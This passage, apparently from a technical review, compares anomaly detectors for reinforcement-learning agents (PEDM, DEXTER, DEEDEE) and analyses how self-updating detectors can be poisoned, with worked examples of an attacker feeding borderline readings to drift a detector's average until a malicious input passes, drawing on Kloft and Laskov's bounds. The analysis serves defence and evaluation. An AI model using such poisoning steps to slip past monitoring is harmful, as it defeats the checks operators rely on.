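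DEXTER was weaker than PEDM when a fault was large and immediate. Nasvytis and colleagues also tested constant faults and independent noise, including changed body mass and disturbed actions. On the severe versions in Cart Pole, PEDM had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 and raised an alarm within three steps on average. DEXTER had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.71 and took at least 50 steps to raise an alarm. On the minor versions, DEXTER did better than PEDM in four of five cases.

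They expected this pattern because DEXTER needs a window of observations before it can respond. But this delay does not obviously explain why DEXTER had a lower AUROC for the severe version of a fault than for the minor one in nine of ten comparisons. They suggest combining the two detectors.

### Two statistics instead of 794

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept DEXTER's windows and isolation forests but reduced its 794 statistics per variable to two. The first is the average of the window. The second measures how similar the latest reading is to the others in the window:

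k = s · exp(−D/σ²), with D = Σ (x_last − xᵢ)².

The settings s and σ control the sensitivity. The table gives AUROCs for the correlated noise, averaged over the three noise levels. In the Reacher task, a robot arm moves to a target.

| Task and noise | PEDM | OCD | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, observations, one-step | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Cart Pole, observations, two-step | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
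| Reacher, observations, one-step | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Reacher, observations, two-step | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Cart Pole, true state, one-step | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Cart Pole, true state, two-step | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reacher, true state, one-step | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Reacher, true state, two-step | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

DEEDEE's advantage is largest in Reacher, while the two detectors are close in Cart Pole. The paper overstates DEEDEE's results for observation noise. It claims that DEEDEE beat DEXTER in seven of twelve tests and PEDM in all twelve, but its figures show six wins and a tie against DEXTER, and one loss to PEDM.

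The other detectors' scores in these tests match the 2024 scores to two decimal places, so they may come from the earlier experiments. Aljaafari and colleagues also tuned σ on 100 additional episodes. If those episodes contained the anomalies, they tuned DEEDEE using information that an operator facing an unknown change would not have.

On 45 episodes of 100 steps, DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, PEDM in 4 minutes and DEXTER in 20 minutes. Combining DEEDEE's two statistics improved detection of light one-step observation noise in Cart Pole, where the AUROC was 0.80 with the average alone, 0.70 with the similarity alone and 0.90 with both.

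Aljaafari and colleagues do not describe either statistic as related to time or explain why DEEDEE detects correlated noise. Based on the calculation for windows of ten, the noise may be detectable because correlation makes the window's average vary almost three times as much and brings the latest reading closer to the earlier ones. With a variance of 1, the expected value of D is 18 for independent noise and 3.9 for φ = 0.95.

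DEXTER and DEEDEE use only the observed states. A new policy that moves the arm more smoothly would change the window statistics, so both detectors could flag a harmless update. Both detected noise in the observations and noise in the true state, but neither has an output that distinguishes the two. A dirty lens, a worn joint, a new policy or an attack could all trigger the same alarm.

### A detector that follows the drift

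If the environment keeps changing, a fixed reference set becomes outdated, and the obvious solution is to refit the detector to recent experience. Sekeh and Zhang (2026), in *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer*, argue that most detection methods optimise only for the current step, without accounting for later changes in the environment. They separate the error caused by changing the model from the error caused by the changing environment, and use reinforcement learning to choose updates that reduce how often the detector wrongly accepts foreign inputs over time.

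An example shows why refitting is risky when there is an attacker. Suppose a sensor reading has a standard deviation of 1 and an average that starts at 0. The detector raises an alarm when a reading differs from its recorded average by more than 3. Without drift, it flags 0.27% of clean readings.

If the true average rises by 0.01 per step, a fixed detector flags 2.3% of clean readings after 100 steps, 16% after 200 and 50% after 300.

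A detector with a running average replaces its recorded average m after each accepted reading x:

m_new = m + λ(x − m).

With an update rate λ of 0.05, the recorded average settles about 0.2 behind the true one, because at that gap it moves by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per step, as fast as the true average drifts. The detector then flags only about 0.4% of clean readings, however long the drift lasts.

An attacker who controls the readings can use the same rule to shift the recorded average. Always reporting a value just under 3 above the average raises it by almost 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 per step, 15 times as fast as the natural drift. After 47 such steps without an alarm, the detector accepts a reading of 10, which would have set off the alarm at the start.

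A slower update rate restrains the attacker but also makes the detector lag further behind:

| Update rate | Lag behind the drift | Clean readings flagged | Attacker's largest shift per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 2.9% | 0.03 |
| 0.005 | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually | 0.015 |

In the last row, the detector loses track of the drift. As it falls behind, it rejects more of the high readings that would have moved its average in the right direction. In this example, the detector loses track at any rate below about 0.007, so even the slowest rate that works lets an attacker move the average about twice as fast as the natural drift.

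Also updating on flagged readings would keep the detector's average from falling behind real changes, but an attacker willing to cause alarms could then move that average by any amount in one step. An attack budget would limit the damage more effectively. If the attacker could change each reading by at most 1, the recorded average could not settle more than about 1 away from its correct value.

### Kloft and Laskov's bounds

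*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses this attack for detectors of computer break-ins. The detector stores the average c of its data points and flags any input farther than a radius r from it. With a Gaussian kernel, this is equivalent to thresholding a density estimate, because the squared distance from the average becomes a constant minus twice the average height of the kernel bumps at the input.

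The attacker knows the detector and can add data but not change what is already stored. The best attack places each new point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the input that the attacker eventually wants accepted. If the detector gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/n, i attack points move its average by

i/n

radii. In the sensor example, n is 20 and the radius is 3, which gives the shift of 0.15 per step.

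A detector that keeps all its past points is much harder for an attacker to shift. If it starts with n points, i attack points move its average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. With n = 20, a shift of five radii takes at least 2,948 attack points, compared with 100 for the forgetting detector. But the average of all past readings lags behind a steady drift by at least half of the total change. With a drift of 0.01 per step, the lag reaches 3 within 600 steps, and at that lag half of the clean readings raise an alarm.

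Kloft and Laskov also examined which point the detector should discard when a new one arrives. The attacker makes roughly the same steady progress whether the detector removes the oldest point or a random one. They expected that removing the stored point nearest to the new one would give more protection, since this preserves the variety of the data, but an optimised attack still made steady progress, and did so faster in higher dimensions. In tests with real web traffic and 20 kinds of exploit, the attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of the 250 original points before the detector accepted the exploit.

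The prospects are better when the attacker controls only part of the data. If a share ν of the points comes from the attacker, the expected shift can never exceed

ν/(1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.05 radii. For the 20 exploits, the attacker would have needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. A simulation with one of them agreed well with the theory, which put the necessary share at 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

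This limit protects an agent less than it protects a busy web server. An attacker who alters observations does not compete with other users' traffic and may alter every reading, in which case there is no limit. The uniform attack in Villanueva and colleagues' tests altered about half of the observations, and at that share the limit is a full radius.

As a further safeguard, the detector can monitor its false-positive rate on clean data, which rises if an attack moves the accepted region far enough to exclude normal inputs. When the rate exceeds a set limit, the detector returns to an earlier safe version and stops updating. A limit of 0.5% worked well in the web-traffic experiments.

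However, the theory assumes that clean data stay centred on the same point. Real drift also raises the false-positive rate, so the safeguard would switch off the updates that the detector needs. In the sensor example with no attacker, a detector with an update rate of 0.01 flags 2.9% of clean readings under ordinary drift, above the 0.5% limit.

### What each remedy costs

Delaying updates gives the operator time to examine new data before the detector learns from them. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting the data in a cache, for instance for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. The delay also makes the detector lag further behind the drift. If the sensor detector refits every 100 steps to the average of the last 100, it is about 0.5 behind the drift just after a refit and 1.5 behind just before the next, when it flags about 7% of clean readings.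 The check also requires some data known to be clean, because an attack that lasts for the whole caching period looks like ordinary drift.

This remedy is easier to apply to policy updates because the operator knows when they happen. The new policy can first run in a simulator or a protected test area and record its own reference set. This takes time before every release, and the new set's quality depends on how closely the test setting matches the real environment. Recording some random actions, as Villanueva and colleagues did, may make smaller updates less disruptive because the reference set then includes observations outside the current policy's usual path.

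When an environment switches between a few known conditions, an operator can keep a separate density model for each. Suppose a factory robot moves at about 1.0 metres per second when empty and 0.4 when loaded. Having a model for each speed avoids false alarms whenever the load changes. The models do not learn from new data, so an attacker cannot gradually shift them.

Each model has less data, though. By Chen's formula, dividing a reference set equally among four models increases the error by about 26% when each transition has eight numbers. The detector also needs a way to select the right model. If it accepts any speed that fits either model, an attacker can report 0.4 while the empty robot is moving at 1.0. A scale under the load could provide this, provided the attacker cannot alter its reading. Conditions that nobody anticipated will have no model.

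A detector can also include the context in a single density instead of using separate models, for example p(s′|s,a,w), where w is the weight of the load. This also covers partial loads. But adding a ninth number to a transition of eight raises the data needed to halve the error from 64 times as much to about 90 times as much. An attacker can also target the context, because a false weight can make a false speed look normal.

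A detector can also treat the state and action as context by modeling only p(s′|s,a). It then ignores how often the agent visits a state and how it chooses its actions, so neither a policy update nor the true observations after a missed attack should raise its score. In practice, the model has to predict transitions in states where it has little data, and its errors may be large there. If it does predict well, the operator loses a useful warning that the agent has entered unfamiliar states. Physical drift still changes p(s′|s,a), so the detector still needs refitting.

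Human reviewers can use information the detector lacks, such as a maintenance record or the time of a software release. But their time is limited, and at ten steps per second, even the sensor detector's initial false-positive rate of 0.27% produces about 97 false alarms an hour. Grouping consecutive alarms reduces the workload but delays the response, perhaps until it is too late to keep the pole from falling. Reviewers who have only the observations may also misjudge them, as Franzmeyer and colleagues' participants did with many of the clean clips.
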